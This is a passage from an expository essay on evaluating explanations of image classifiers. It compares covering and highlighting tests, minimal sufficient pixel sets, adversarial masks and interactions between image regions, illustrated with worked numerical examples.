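Covering can miss a region that the classifier used. Suppose a different network recognises chocolate sauce from either the spoon or the jar. Covering the spoon might lower the probability only from 0.80 to 0.78, because the jar still supports the label. This small drop would not mean that the network ignored the spoon. Novello and colleagues give the example of a face, where hiding one eye or the mouth may barely change the prediction, while hiding both changes it a lot.

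A defender of covering can reply that the small drop correctly shows that the network would have made the same decision without the spoon. This reply is sound if an explanation only has to identify what the decision depended on. It is weaker if a faithful explanation must identify everything that drove the decision, since the network may have used the spoon even though the jar could have replaced it.

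The better reply is that backup evidence can make a small drop misleading but gives no reason to dismiss a large one that exceeds the controls. A tester who finds a small drop can also cover more objects. Suppose hiding the jar alone gives 0.75 and hiding both the jar and the spoon gives 0.15. Hiding the spoon makes a difference of only 0.02 while the jar is visible, but 0.60 once the jar is hidden. This shows the spoon's influence without any highlighting.

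It is hard to know what to hide together with the spoon. A grid of 7 by 7 patches has 1,176 pairs and far more combinations of three or more. Novello and colleagues reduce the computation by hiding random sets of patches and estimating statistically which pairs matter jointly. They mention a puma's whiskers as a case where the effect appears only when several areas are hidden at once. When the evidence is spread over the whole picture, as in detecting AI-generated images, even hiding pairs may not be enough.

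### Masks that break a prediction

A more serious objection is that a cover can destroy a prediction without removing the evidence for it. Some masks work like adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to a picture, often invisible to people, that make a classifier give a wrong answer. Dabkowski and Gal show a picture that a classifier confidently recognises as a "tabby cat". After they apply a nearly invisible mask, the classifier no longer recognises the cat, although a person still sees it clearly.

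Such masks come from methods that search for the most damaging cover. Fong and Vedaldi call their search the deletion game. It looks for the mask m that minimises

λ‖1 − m‖₁ + f_c(Φ(x₀; m))

Here x₀ is the picture, Φ applies the mask and f_c is the score of the class. The mask has a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel, where 1 leaves the pixel unchanged and 0 replaces it completely. The first term penalises the amount hidden, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Because the mask can take values in between, the search can add a faint pattern to the picture instead of hiding an object. With black as the filler, for example, a mask value of 0.97 changes a pixel's brightness from 100 to 97. In one of Fong and Vedaldi's pictures, the mask added swirls along the rim of a cup. In another, it left a pole in place and put sharp artefacts in the sky. A similar mask could stop the classifier from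 predicting "chocolate sauce" while the spoon, jar and sauce remained visible.

Fong and Vedaldi reduced the problem by making masks smooth and coarse, and by shifting them slightly at random during the search so that they couldn't depend on exact alignment with the pixels. They then turned the masks into simple shapes with hard edges and applied them to 5,000 ImageNet pictures, using a constant colour, noise and blur as fillers. The scores still fell quickly with all three, which suggests that the masks had mostly found real evidence. Dabkowski and Gal also varied the filler at random while training a network to produce masks, but warned that artefacts may still occur.

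The objection is weaker against a text explanation. Nobody adjusts the box around the spoon to do as much damage as possible, so the box is unlikely to contain an adversarial pattern. Heat maps are more vulnerable because they can scatter their highest scores over many separate pixels. *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball* (2019) builds heat maps from adversarial perturbations. These maps had the best deletion score in the paper's comparison but tied for third on insertion. Blurring them improved insertion and made deletion worse. One would expect this pattern if deletion favours maps that exploit the classifier's fragility, but it could also mean that the maps located small pieces of real evidence.

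Cohen and colleagues found a similar pattern with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of a picture and tends to produce scattered maps. SmoothGrad ranked first on three common covering tests for every convolutional network in the study. Those tests also often failed to distinguish real heat maps from randomly selected pixels. Control regions for a scattered map should therefore be equally scattered, because a solid box of the same area would disturb the classifier differently.

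Cohen and colleagues propose a covering test with more realistic fillers. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, repaints the highest-ranked 10 to 50% of the picture to match the classifier's second choice. If the second choice for the chocolate sauce picture were "ice cream", the generator would try to paint ice cream over the spoon. The heat map would then get credit only for a flip to "ice cream", rather than for a flip to any class.

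This excludes many accidental flips, but the new content is itself evidence for ice cream, so it could flip the prediction even if the spoon had never mattered. Cohen and colleagues stop at 50% because beyond that point the generator often flips the prediction just by adding another object. They also give a flip more weight when the evidence for the new class lies in the repainted area or where the original map for that class already placed it. But newly painted ice cream would also meet this condition, and the check relies on the same heat-map method that the test is supposed to evaluate.

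## The case for highlighting

An explanation of a classifier's decision is meant to give the reasons for it, and if those reasons are complete, they should be enough to reach the same decision. If a doctor diagnoses measles and cites the rash and the fever, a colleague who knows only about those symptoms should be able to reach the same diagnosis. If he can't, she has left something out. Highlighting applies this check to a classifier by showing it only the evidence cited in the explanation.

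The covering test does not always reveal that an explanation is incomplete. If a classifier predicts "kingfisher" only when the beak and the plumage are both visible, an explanation that marks only the beak passes the covering test but fails the highlighting test.

Backup evidence, such as a second kingfisher further along the branch, can also shrink the drop in score from covering the first bird. Highlighting the first bird hides the second, so the second can't affect the score. In *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2024) conclude that a low deletion score measures how good the model is on particular types of images, not how good the explanation is. They have a stake in this conclusion, since their tool, ReX, builds explanations by adding pixels to a blank picture and did better than the other tools on insertion.

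### Minimal sufficient pixel sets

The whole picture always preserves the prediction, so passing the highlighting test means little unless the region is small. In 2017 Dabkowski and Gal therefore looked for the smallest sufficient region, the smallest part of a picture that alone allows a confident classification. Their score uses the tightest rectangular crop that contains the whole region:

s = log(max(a, 0.05)) − log(p)

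Here a is the crop's share of the picture's area, and p is the probability of the class when the classifier receives only the crop, enlarged to full size. Lower scores are better. A crop of a quarter of the picture with a probability of 0.80 scores −1.16, while the whole picture at 0.90 scores 0.11. Grad-CAM++ followed in 2018 with the average drop. This metric multiplies the picture by its heat map, which darkens the unimportant parts, and measures the share of confidence that the classifier loses. The average drop has no penalty for size, so a map that is equally bright everywhere gets a perfect score because it leaves the picture unchanged.

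A group of researchers centred on King's College London has since given the smallest sufficient region a formal definition, based on a theory of when one event causes another. In the version by Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, S is a minimal sufficient pixel set if it meets two conditions:

1. With only S visible and a filler everywhere else, the classifier's top prediction is the same as for the full picture.
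2. No smaller set within S meets the first condition.

In the kingfisher picture, the beak and plumage together preserve the prediction, with a probability of 0.70. Suppose that neither does so alone and that no other pair of regions does either. The beak and plumage are then a minimal sufficient set. Adding the water raises the probability to 0.85, but the larger set isn't minimal because the water isn't needed. The plumage, water and branch also preserve the prediction, at 0.60, and form a second minimal set because no two of them are enough. A picture can therefore have several minimal sets of different sizes.

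Finding an exactly minimal set is computationally intractable for a real picture, so ReX approximates one:

1. Divide the picture into four parts and classify it with every combination of parts hidden.
2. Give each part a score called responsibility. According to *You Only Explain Once* (2023), a part that preserves the prediction by itself scores 1, and a part that needs four others scores 1/5. ReX discards parts with no influence.
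3. Subdivide the parts in the combinations that preserved the prediction, and test them in the same way.
4. Repeat the whole process from different random divisions, 20 times by default, and combine the results into a ranking of pixels.
5. Add pixels to a blank picture in the order of the ranking until the original prediction returns.

If the four parts were the four regions of the kingfisher picture, the beak and plumage would each score 1/2, and the water and branch 1/3. The last step would add the beak and plumage, then stop. The result is certainly sufficient with the chosen filler, because the classifier's output has just confirmed it, but it may contain a few unnecessary pixels.

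The sets are usually small. Chockler and colleagues report averages of 3 to 5% of the picture. In *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) ran ReX on 15 classifiers and 1,000 ImageNet pictures. The average set size ranged from about 5% of the picture for a ConvNeXt model to 25% for an Inception model. They also measured how much the sets of different classifiers overlapped, from 0 for no shared pixels to 1 for identical sets. The average overlap between the best models of five architectures was only 0.14 to 0.30. A region that is enough for one classifier may therefore fail to explain another, even when both give the same label.

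A highlighted region can preserve the top prediction while losing most of the confidence. In *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, Kelly and Chockler (2025) show a picture that a ResNet50 classifies as a washbasin with a confidence of 0.6. The sufficient set of pixels has a confidence of 0.04 and keeps the label only because the other 999 classes score even lower. That is weak support for claiming that the region accounts for the decision. Kelly and Chockler let the tester require a minimum share of the original confidence. With a share of 0.9, the washbasin region would have to reach 0.54. Without such a threshold, a highlighting test needs to report how far the confidence drops as well as whether the class changes.

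### Matching the activations

A classifier could give the highlighted picture the same label as the full one for different reasons. Suhail, Anand and Sethi (2025), in *Activation Matching for Explanation Generation*, try to prevent this by looking for a small region that preserves the network's internal activations as well as its prediction. They train a small network, an autoencoder, to produce a mask m with values near 1 for visible pixels and near 0 for hidden ones. If x is the picture, the highlighted picture is e = m ⊙ x, where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The main training term is

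L_act = Σ_ℓ α_ℓ d(φ_ℓ(x), φ_ℓ(e))

where φ_ℓ gives the activations of layer ℓ, d is a distance such as the mean squared error, and α_ℓ is the weight of the layer. Two more terms keep the class probabilities and the top prediction the same. Others penalise large masks, ragged masks and values between 0 and 1. A final term puts random content into the hidden area and penalises the mask if the prediction changes, so the region can't depend on a single filler.

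Suhail and colleagues applied the method to a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, matching activations at five layers. About 5% of the pixels were enough for an image of an Entlebucher, a Swiss breed of dog, and about 2% for an otter. For a wooden toilet seat that the classifier had labelled "paint brush", the mask kept the decorative print on the seat. The print plausibly explains the error, and an explanation that marked only the object would not have shown this.

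These are single examples, and the paper gives no benchmark results or figures for how closely the activations matched. In the early layers of a convolutional network, the match can only be partial, because each activation depends on a small patch of the picture and will generally change if that patch is blank. Training also balances the match against the size of the mask, and Suhail and colleagues weighted size heavily. The method makes it more likely that the highlighted picture and the full one trigger similar computations, but doesn't guarantee it.

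### What a preserved prediction shows

If the prediction stays the same under highlighting, the region is enough for this classifier with this filler. That conclusion still requires a check of the label the classifier gives to a fully hidden image. If that label matches the original prediction, the minimal sufficient set is empty under Kelly and Chockler's definition, and a highlighting test of any region would be worthless. A second control, as with covering, is to repeat the test on random regions of the same size.

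The filler can supply part of the evidence. In *Activation-Deactivation*, Chanchal, Kelly and Chockler (2025) used four ordinary fillers to search for sufficient sets in a picture of an ibex. Each set preserved the label "ibex" in an EfficientNet-V2, but none included any part of the animal. Their own method, which avoids fillers by switching off activations inside the network, found a set that did overlap with the ibex. They also pasted sufficient sets onto 100 photographs of other classes. Even the sets from their own method, which had to keep at least 90% of the original confidence, preserved the prediction on only about 20% of these backgrounds. This test is harsh because the new backgrounds contain evidence for other classes, but it shows how much a set's sufficiency depends on its surroundings.

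A region that is enough alone to get the full picture's label can also lose that label when more of the picture is visible. Kelly and Chockler found a small set of pixels that a ResNet50 labelled "ladybug", like the full picture. When they added 10 or 20 more pixels from the same photograph (the paper gives both numbers), the label changed to "eft", a young newt.

A preserved prediction also doesn't show that the classifier relied on the highlighted region in the full picture. In the kingfisher example, highlighting the beak and plumage preserves the prediction, but so does highlighting the plumage, water and branch. Neither result shows which evidence mattered when everything was visible, or whether another region would have done just as well. Defenders of highlighting have to accept this limit. The test checks whether the stated reasons are enough for the classifier to make its prediction,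 which is part of what a faithful explanation needs. But an explanation can pass by giving reasons that the classifier didn't use.

### What a lost prediction shows

If the classifier no longer makes its original prediction, the explanation may have left out something it needs, such as the plate around the spoon, or the classifier may be unable to cope with a mostly blank picture. Kelly and colleagues, who compared 15 classifiers, acknowledge that virtually every masked picture ReX creates is unlike the training pictures. They suggest that the Inception models need larger pixel sets because they handle such pictures less well. If so, the same explanation could fail on an Inception model and pass on a ConvNeXt for reasons unrelated to its faithfulness.

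Changing the filler helps to separate the two causes. Shitole, Li and colleagues compared black with heavy blur on a VGG network in *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020). Regions of a given size were sufficient for more pictures with blur than with black, which they attribute to the artificial edges that black creates around a region. A tester can also put back one hidden part at a time. If the prediction returns only when the plate reappears, the explanation probably should have mentioned the plate. If any background patch of the same size brings the prediction back, the blank canvas is the more likely cause. The 2024 study of textual explanations made no such checks, so we can't know how many of the texts that failed its highlighting test were incomplete.

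### Confident predictions on meaningless pixels

Critics of highlighting can point out that some regions pass the test but make no sense to people. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) studied this in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, using CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes. Starting from the full picture, they repeatedly hid the pixel whose removal lowered the network's confidence least, until only 5% of the pixels remained. The table shows the accuracy of three networks in per cent. The first three columns of figures are for networks trained on full pictures, and the last is for new networks trained only on the reduced pictures.

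| Network | Full pictures | Selected 5% | Random 5% | New network, selected 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 10.0 | 92.5 |
| ResNet18 | 95.2 | 94.8 | 10.1 | 95.0 |
| VGG16 | 93.7 | 93.3 | 10.0 | 92.6 |

The networks were slightly more confident on the selected pixels than on the full pictures. Four people who tried to classify 100 of the reduced pictures got 19.2% right on average, where guessing would give 10%. On ImageNet, an Inception v3 needed an average of 9% of the picture to reach 90% confidence, and the pixels often lay outside the object. In a picture of a pizza, they were mostly on the rim of the plate and the table. Carter and colleagues use the term overinterpretation for cases where a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in pixels with no recognisable content.

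Defenders of highlighting can reply that it has revealed a fact about the classifier, and that the classifier's real reason can look implausible, as with the aquarium behind the jay. Carter and colleagues similarly argue that if a network relies only on implausible patterns, a faithful explanation method should output them, and a method that favours sensible-looking regions would mislead its users.

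This reply depends on whether its "if" holds. The experiment shows that the selected pixels are enough, and the comparison with random pixels shows that not just any 5% would do. It doesn't show that the networks relied on those pixels when the rest of the picture was visible. The search may also have created some of the evidence, even though Carter and colleagues stress that their pictures, unlike adversarial examples, contain only original pixels. Scattered pixels on a uniform background form a pattern of dots that wasn't in the original photograph, and the search could choose among an enormous number of such patterns.

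Carter and colleagues use the last column of the table to argue that the pixels carry real statistical signals, since new networks trained on them did well on test pictures. But the first network had already predicted a class when it guided the selection, so the new networks may have learned from the positions of the remaining pixels, which could reveal that prediction. A second ResNet18, also trained on full pictures, got only 25.8% right on the pixels selected with the first. This suggests that much of what made the pixels sufficient was specific to the first network.

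As with covering, the problem is less serious for a text, because its region doesn't come from such a search. If a highlighted region of plumage preserves the prediction and random regions of the same size don't, an accidental pattern is unlikely to be the reason.

The evidence conflicts on whether a very small sufficient set is a useful warning that a prediction is wrong. In their CIFAR-10 study, Carter and colleagues found smaller sets for misclassified pictures than for correctly classified ones. Kelly and colleagues found slightly larger sets for misclassified ImageNet pictures. The conflict may come from the method, because the studies used different networks and pictures, and only Carter and colleagues required a minimum confidence.

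### Several sufficient regions in one picture

Another objection is that highlighting can't single out one explanation if several separate regions each preserve the prediction. Shitole and colleagues measured how often this happens. They divided each of the 50,000 pictures in the ImageNet validation set into a 7 by 7 grid of patches and looked for minimal combinations that kept at least 90% of a VGG network's original confidence. Their search started from the patches with the highest heat-map scores, added one patch at a time and kept up to 15 of the best combinations at each step. Ten patches, about a fifth of the area, or fewer were enough for 80% of the pictures.

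The paper's figures for the number of separate regions are inconsistent. It gives an average of 1.87 non-overlapping regions per picture for the widest search, but its breakdown for the same search has 79% of pictures with one region, 15% with two and 3% with three or four, which implies an average of about 1.2.

Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023) later found more in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, searching 3,923 ImageNet pictures for non-overlapping regions that a ResNet50 gave the original label. With the same 90% threshold, 48% of the pictures had at least two such regions. Without a threshold, 92% did. They also criticise the earlier search for accepting a region when another class scores higher on it. This matters little at the 90% threshold, where 94% of the earlier method's results on ImageNet were for the top prediction, but it is a bigger problem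 at a threshold near zero, where only 2% were.

Here too, a defender of highlighting can reply that having several sufficient regions is a property of the classifier, and that highlighting is how one discovers it. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening give the example of a picture of a tennis player that ResNet50 labels "racket". Two of the sufficient regions contain part of the racket, each with a confidence of about 0.23. A third contains part of the player's shorts and scores 0.25. A user who saw only a region with the racket would think that the classifier had learned what a racket looks like. The third region suggests that it has also learned to associate rackets with the clothes people wear when holding them.

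Seeing several regions can help people predict what a classifier will do. Shitole and colleagues showed 60 students pairs of partly hidden pictures and asked which of the two the classifier would label with more confidence. One group had a diagram of up to three sufficient regions, which also showed how the confidence fell as patches disappeared from each. On average, they answered 86% of the 10 questions correctly, compared with 53% and 54% for two groups that each had a different kind of heat map. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) reports an average of 57% without an explanation, so the heat maps didn't help.

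However, part of the benefit came from removing patches. Another group saw the sufficient regions without the diagram of falling confidence, and scored significantly lower than the group that saw the full version. The regions alone didn't show them which patches within a region the classifier could do without.

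## How redundant and cooperating regions separate the two tests

Covering and highlighting can rank two explanations in opposite orders even when the filler removes all of a region's evidence and adds none. Covering measures what the mentioned region S contributes when the rest of the picture is visible, while highlighting measures what S contributes when the rest is hidden. These contributions differ whenever the effect of S depends on what else is visible.

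### The interaction identity

Call the two contributions C and G:

C = v(N) − v(N without S)

G = v(S) − v(nothing)

C is the covering drop, and G is the gain from revealing S on an empty picture. The highlighting drop is therefore v(N) − v(nothing) − G. For a given picture and filler, v(N) and v(nothing) are the same for every explanation, so the explanation with the largest G has the smallest highlighting drop.

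To find out when C and G differ, it helps to split the score into the contributions of single regions and of combinations. Hama, Mase and Owen (2022), in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, use such a split to analyse the areas under deletion and insertion curves. Every set of regions u gets a value Δ_u, which is the part of the score that appears only once all the regions in u are visible. For a single region a, this is v(a) − v(nothing). For a pair, it is v(a, b) − v(a) − v(b) + v(nothing), which is what the two add together beyond their separate gains. The general formula is

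Δ_u = Σ_{w ⊆ u} (−1)^(|u| − |w|) v(w)

where |u| is the number of regions in u. The score of any selection T is the sum of Δ_u over all the sets that lie entirely within T, including the empty set, whose value is v(nothing). The difference between C and G then follows:

1. Hiding S removes every Δ_u whose set includes at least one region in S, so C is the sum of these values.
2. Revealing only S adds every Δ_u whose set is non-empty and lies entirely within S, so G is the sum of these.
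3. Subtracting G from C leaves the sets that include at least one region in S and at least one outside it.

In symbols,

C − G = v(N) − v(N without S) − v(S) + v(nothing) = Σ Δ_u, over all u with regions both inside and outside S.

The difference between the two contributions is thus the sum of all interactions between S and the rest of the picture. S and the rest mainly cooperate if this sum is positive and are mainly redundant if it is negative. If the classifier is additive, so that each region adds a fixed amount whatever else is visible, every interaction is zero and both tests rank the explanations of a picture in the same order.

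In the original kingfisher example, the beak and plumage have C = 0.70 and G = 0.70, so the sum is zero. In the variant where the water and branch alone score 0.80, C falls to 0.10 and the sum is −0.60. A sum of zero doesn't prove that the classifier is additive, because positive and negative interactions can cancel.

### AND rules and OR rules

The extreme cases are an AND rule, where the classifier makes its prediction only if regions a and b are both visible, and an OR rule, where either region is enough. For an explanation that names only a, the table compares these two rules with an additive rule.

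| Rule | v(nothing) | v(a) | v(b) | v(a, b) | C | G | C − G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Under the AND rule, the explanation gets the best possible covering score even though it names only half of the evidence, and it gets the worst possible highlighting score. Under the OR rule, the two scores are reversed. An explanation that names both a and b gets a perfect score on both tests under all three rules.

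*Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs*, a technical note from 2023, describes a network's output as a sum of AND terms and OR terms. An AND term counts when all its regions are visible, and an OR term counts when at least one is. C − G then equals the sum of the AND terms that include regions both inside and outside S, minus the sum of the OR terms that do. Four runs of the classifier determine C − G but not how it splits between AND and OR terms, because different combinations of terms can produce the same outputs. The note uses the split with the fewest and smallest terms.

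*Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning Over-Fitted Features* (2024) claims that only a few of these terms have a noticeable effect in a trained network. According to the paper, their number grows roughly in proportion to the number of input variables, although the number of possible combinations doubles with each new variable. If this holds for a given classifier and picture, a large disagreement between covering and highlighting may come from a few combinations that a tester could identify.

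### A worked reversal

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "fire engine", and the picture has three regions: the ladder (a), the cab (b) and the wheels (c). These probabilities are invented:

| Visible | nothing | a | b | c | a, b | a, c | b, c | a, b, c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.90 |

Method A names the ladder and method B names the cab. Their scores are:

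| Explanation | Covering drop (C) | Highlighting drop | G | C − G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: ladder | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.20 | +0.15 |
| B: cab | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.50 | −0.30 |

Method A does better on the covering test, and method B does better on the highlighting test. The cab scores highest when shown alone, but the ladder and wheels still score 0.70 when the cab is covered. Covering the ladder leaves the other two regions with a score of only 0.55, even though the ladder scores low when shown alone.

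The individual interactions explain the signs. The ladder and cab have an interaction of +0.15, the ladder and wheels +0.45, and the cab and wheels 0. The interaction of all three is −0.45 because the cab partly duplicates what the ladder and wheels do together, which is to add 0.70 to an empty picture but only 0.40 once the cab is visible. The interactions involving the ladder sum to 0.15 + 0.45 − 0.45 = +0.15, and those involving the cab sum to 0.15 + 0 − 0.45 = −0.30.

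For any two explanations, the difference in C equals the difference in G plus the difference in the interaction, C − G. Here, 0.15 = −0.30 + 0.45. A reversal therefore happens only if the interactions of the two regions differ by more than their gains do, and in the opposite direction. The same is true of averages over a set of pictures. In the 2024 study of textual explanations, where SAT and NLX-GPT swapped places, an average difference of only 0.06 in their interactions would account for the swap in the drops, if both tests used the same pictures and regions.

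### Why one ranking may not win on both curves

Hama and colleagues point out that an interaction between regions contributes to an insertion curve only after all of its regions have appeared. By the same logic, it stops contributing to a deletion curve as soon as any of them is removed. When two regions are redundant, a good insertion order therefore adds the second copy late, while a good deletion order removes both copies early.

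One of their examples has three regions that add 3, 2 and 1 to the score by themselves, with a negative interaction between the first two. Let this interaction be −1.5, so that the full score is 4.5. The table gives the sum of the scores along each curve, from the first point to the last.

| Order | Insertion scores | Sum (high is good) | Deletion scores | Sum (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
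| 1, 2, 3 | 0, 3, 3.5, 4.5 | 11 | 4.5, 3, 1, 0 | 8.5 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0, 3, 4, 4.5 | 11.5 | 4.5, 3, 2, 0 | 9.5 |

The second order is the best of all six for insertion, and the first is the best for deletion, so no heat map could be best on both tests, even if its maker understood the classifier perfectly. Hama and colleagues use the example to show that Shapley values, a standard way of dividing a score fairly among its contributors, don't always give the best insertion order. Ranking the regions by Shapley value here gives 1, 2, 3, which happens to be the best deletion order.

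Interactions also change the score of an uninformative ranking. Under the AND rule with two regions, both possible orders have deletion and insertion areas of 0.25, which looks good for deletion but bad for insertion. Under the OR rule, both areas are 0.75. Hama and colleagues prove that random orders have equal deletion and insertion areas on average, whatever the interactions. An area is therefore easier to interpret when compared with the area for a random order on the same classifier.

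### Interactions that come from the probability scale

A classifier can add up evidence and still have interactions in its probabilities. Hama and colleagues make this point about logistic regression, which adds up evidence and then converts the total into a probability along an S-shaped curve. Suppose two regions each add 4 to the total. If an empty picture starts at −2, the probability rises from 0.12 to 0.88 with one region and to almost 1 with both. Each region then has C = 0.12 and G = 0.76, which looks like redundancy. If the empty picture starts at −6, each region has C = 0.76 and G = 0.12, and the same regions seem to cooperate.

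Within one picture, this kind of interaction can't reverse a ranking, because the region that adds more to the total has both the larger C and the larger G. The ranking can still reverse when scores are averaged over several pictures. Suppose one picture starts at −2 and another at −6. Method A selects a useful region only in the second picture, method B selects one only in the first, and each selects an irrelevant region in the other picture. Method A averages C = 0.38 and G = 0.06, and method B averages C = 0.06 and G = 0.38.

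The guarantee for single pictures also doesn't extend to a classifier with many classes, because a region can change the scores of rival classes too. If two regions each rule out the same strong rival, hiding only one of them makes little difference, even if all the raw scores are additive.

Using raw scores instead of probabilities avoids the effect of the S-shaped curve. But the raw score of the predicted class doesn't reflect the scores of other classes, so it may stay high even when another class scores higher. The probability is closer to the decision being explained.

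### Why necessary and sufficient regions should overlap

The identity concerns the size of the drops, while a separate result about class flips limits how far the two tests can diverge. Suppose that whenever the classifier makes the prediction with some regions visible, it still makes it when more regions are revealed. Then every necessary region overlaps every sufficient region.

The proof is by contradiction:

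1. Let S be a necessary region, so that the classifier loses its prediction when only S is hidden.
2. Let R be a sufficient region, so that the classifier makes its prediction when only R is visible.
3. If R and S had nothing in common, the picture without S would still contain all of R.
4. By the assumption, the classifier would then still make its prediction without S, which contradicts step 1.

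An explanation that passes the highlighting test and one that passes the covering test must therefore overlap. If a picture has several separate sufficient regions, as in the searches described earlier, no part of any one region is necessary, so covering just that region can't change the classifier's answer.

Suppose the only minimal sufficient sets in the kingfisher picture are the beak with the plumage, and the plumage with the water and branch. A necessary region must include at least one element from each set, so the minimal necessary regions are the plumage alone, the beak with the water, and the beak with the branch. The derivation also works in reverse, because the minimal sets that include at least one element from each of these three regions are the two sufficient sets.

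Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues prove this two-way relation for classifiers that can be written as logical formulas in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020). An abductive explanation is a minimal set of feature values that guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features whose values can be changed to alter the prediction while the other features stay fixed. Each abductive explanation is a minimal hitting set of the contrastive ones, meaning that it includes at least one feature from each of them and would no longer do so if any feature were removed. Each contrastive explanation is likewise a minimal hitting set of the abductive ones.

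The paper's example is a decision tree that predicts whether a user reads or skips an item. It predicts "skips" for long items and for short follow-ups by unknown authors, and "reads" for everything else. A short item by a known author in a new thread has two contrastive explanations: the length, and the thread together with the author. The theorem therefore gives two abductive explanations: the length with the thread, and the length with the author. The paper mistakenly gives the first as the only one. The second is also valid because a short item by a known author gets "reads" in any thread.

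*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) notes that, as a consequence, a feature belongs to some abductive explanation exactly when it belongs to some contrastive one. The two kinds of explanation therefore use the same features but group them differently. Finding a smallest hitting set is hard in general, but *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) notes that computing contrastive examples first and deriving a smallest explanation from them is often faster than searching for one directly.

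### Where the assumption fails

In the logical setting, once a set of features guarantees the prediction, revealing more features can't change it, because the guarantee already covers every value they could take. Highlighting gives no such guarantee because it tries only one filler. A region that passes may fail with different surroundings, as when sufficient sets kept their prediction on only about 20% of other photographs. Covering is stricter than the definition of a contrastive explanation because it requires one particular filler to change the prediction, whereas the definition only requires that some change of content does, which might be an adversarial pattern. So the theorem about guarantees doesn't settle whether regions found with a fixed filler must overlap.

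Real classifiers break the assumption. For example, a ResNet50 labelled a set of pixels "ladybug", but changed the label to "eft" when a few more pixels were added. *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods* (Jiang, Khorram and Li, 2022) also shows pictures where a few patches produce more confidence than the whole photograph. The higher confidence doesn't by itself change the prediction, but it means some of the hidden content counted against the class.

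A necessary region and a sufficient region may not overlap. For example, a ladybug's spots may be enough for its label on an empty picture, but the classifier may predict "eft" when only the head is hidden and the spots and a leaf remain visible. The head is then necessary and the spots are sufficient. If this happens with the same filler in both tests, the classifier must have lost its prediction as more of the picture appeared. A tester can look for evidence against the class in the content that was visible under covering but hidden under highlighting.

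### How real networks combine regions

Some image classifiers come close to being additive. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built a network called BagNet that scores small patches separately and averages the results, so changes to distant parts of the picture can't interact in its raw scores. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, its top five classes included the correct one for 87.6% of ImageNet pictures. A classifier can therefore do fairly well when it combines distant regions only by averaging.

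Brendel and Bethge then tested ordinary networks for additivity. They replaced separate patches with their average colour, first one at a time and then all together, and correlated the sum of the individual effects with the joint effect. VGG-16 had few interactions between parts more than 30 pixels apart, while deeper and more accurate networks had more.

This evidence is of limited use for comparing covering with highlighting. The joint effect could correlate perfectly with the sum of the single effects even if it were always twice as large. The test also hid only about a quarter of each picture, whereas highlighting usually hides most of it.

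Jiang and colleagues studied pictures with only a few patches visible. They divided 5,000 ImageNet pictures into 49 patches each and searched for minimal sets of patches that kept at least 90% of the original confidence when the rest were blurred. They then removed patches from these sets and counted the subsets that still kept at least half of the confidence. The table shows averages per picture for some of the networks. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network with design features borrowed from transformers, and Swin and DeiT are transformers. The distilled DeiT was trained partly to imitate a convolutional network.

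| Network | Minimal sets | Patches per set | Subsets with at least half the confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 6.76 | 7.28 | 297 |
| DeiT-S | 8.95 | 7.72 | 2,408 |
| DeiT-S, distilled | 10.22 | 5.77 | 468 |
| Swin-T | 8.90 | 8.01 | 7,268 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 10.28 | 6.14 | 5,360 |
| ConvNeXt-T-3, layer normalization | 9.31 | 6.56 | 3,090 |
| ConvNeXt-T-3, batch normalization | 9.31 | 6.50 | 673 |

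Jiang and colleagues call a network disjunctive if it can rely on any of several small sets of patches but loses confidence quickly when part of a set is removed. This resembles an OR rule between sets and an AND rule within each. They call a network compositional if its confidence declines gradually as patches are removed, which is closer to summing the evidence from each patch. The older convolutional networks and the distilled transformers were more disjunctive, while ConvNeXt and the other transformers were more compositional.

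The number of subsets is hard to interpret by itself. A set of six patches has only 62 smaller, non-empty subsets, so ten such sets have at most 620. ConvNeXt-T's average of 5,360 must therefore come mostly from pictures with much larger sets, unless the count includes some subsets more than once.

The last two rows are the fairest comparison because their minimal sets are almost equal in number and size. The two networks rescale their internal signals differently. Batch normalization, which treats each channel separately, reduced the number of subsets by 78% compared with layer normalization, which works across channels. Jiang and colleagues suggest that batch normalization lets a few strong signals dominate the prediction.

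If they are right, the choice of network could affect which explanation method scores better. In a disjunctive network, an explanation that names one complete set should do well on the highlighting test, but backup sets could keep the covering drop small. An explanation that names only part of a set should do badly on both tests. In a compositional network, both drops should change more gradually as an explanation names more of the evidence. Jiang and colleagues didn't test these predictions, and their minimal sets can overlap, so ten sets aren't ten independent backups. They also stress that the differences are trends over many pictures, and that any of the networks may use either strategy on a particular picture.

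### When a region's evidence comes from elsewhere

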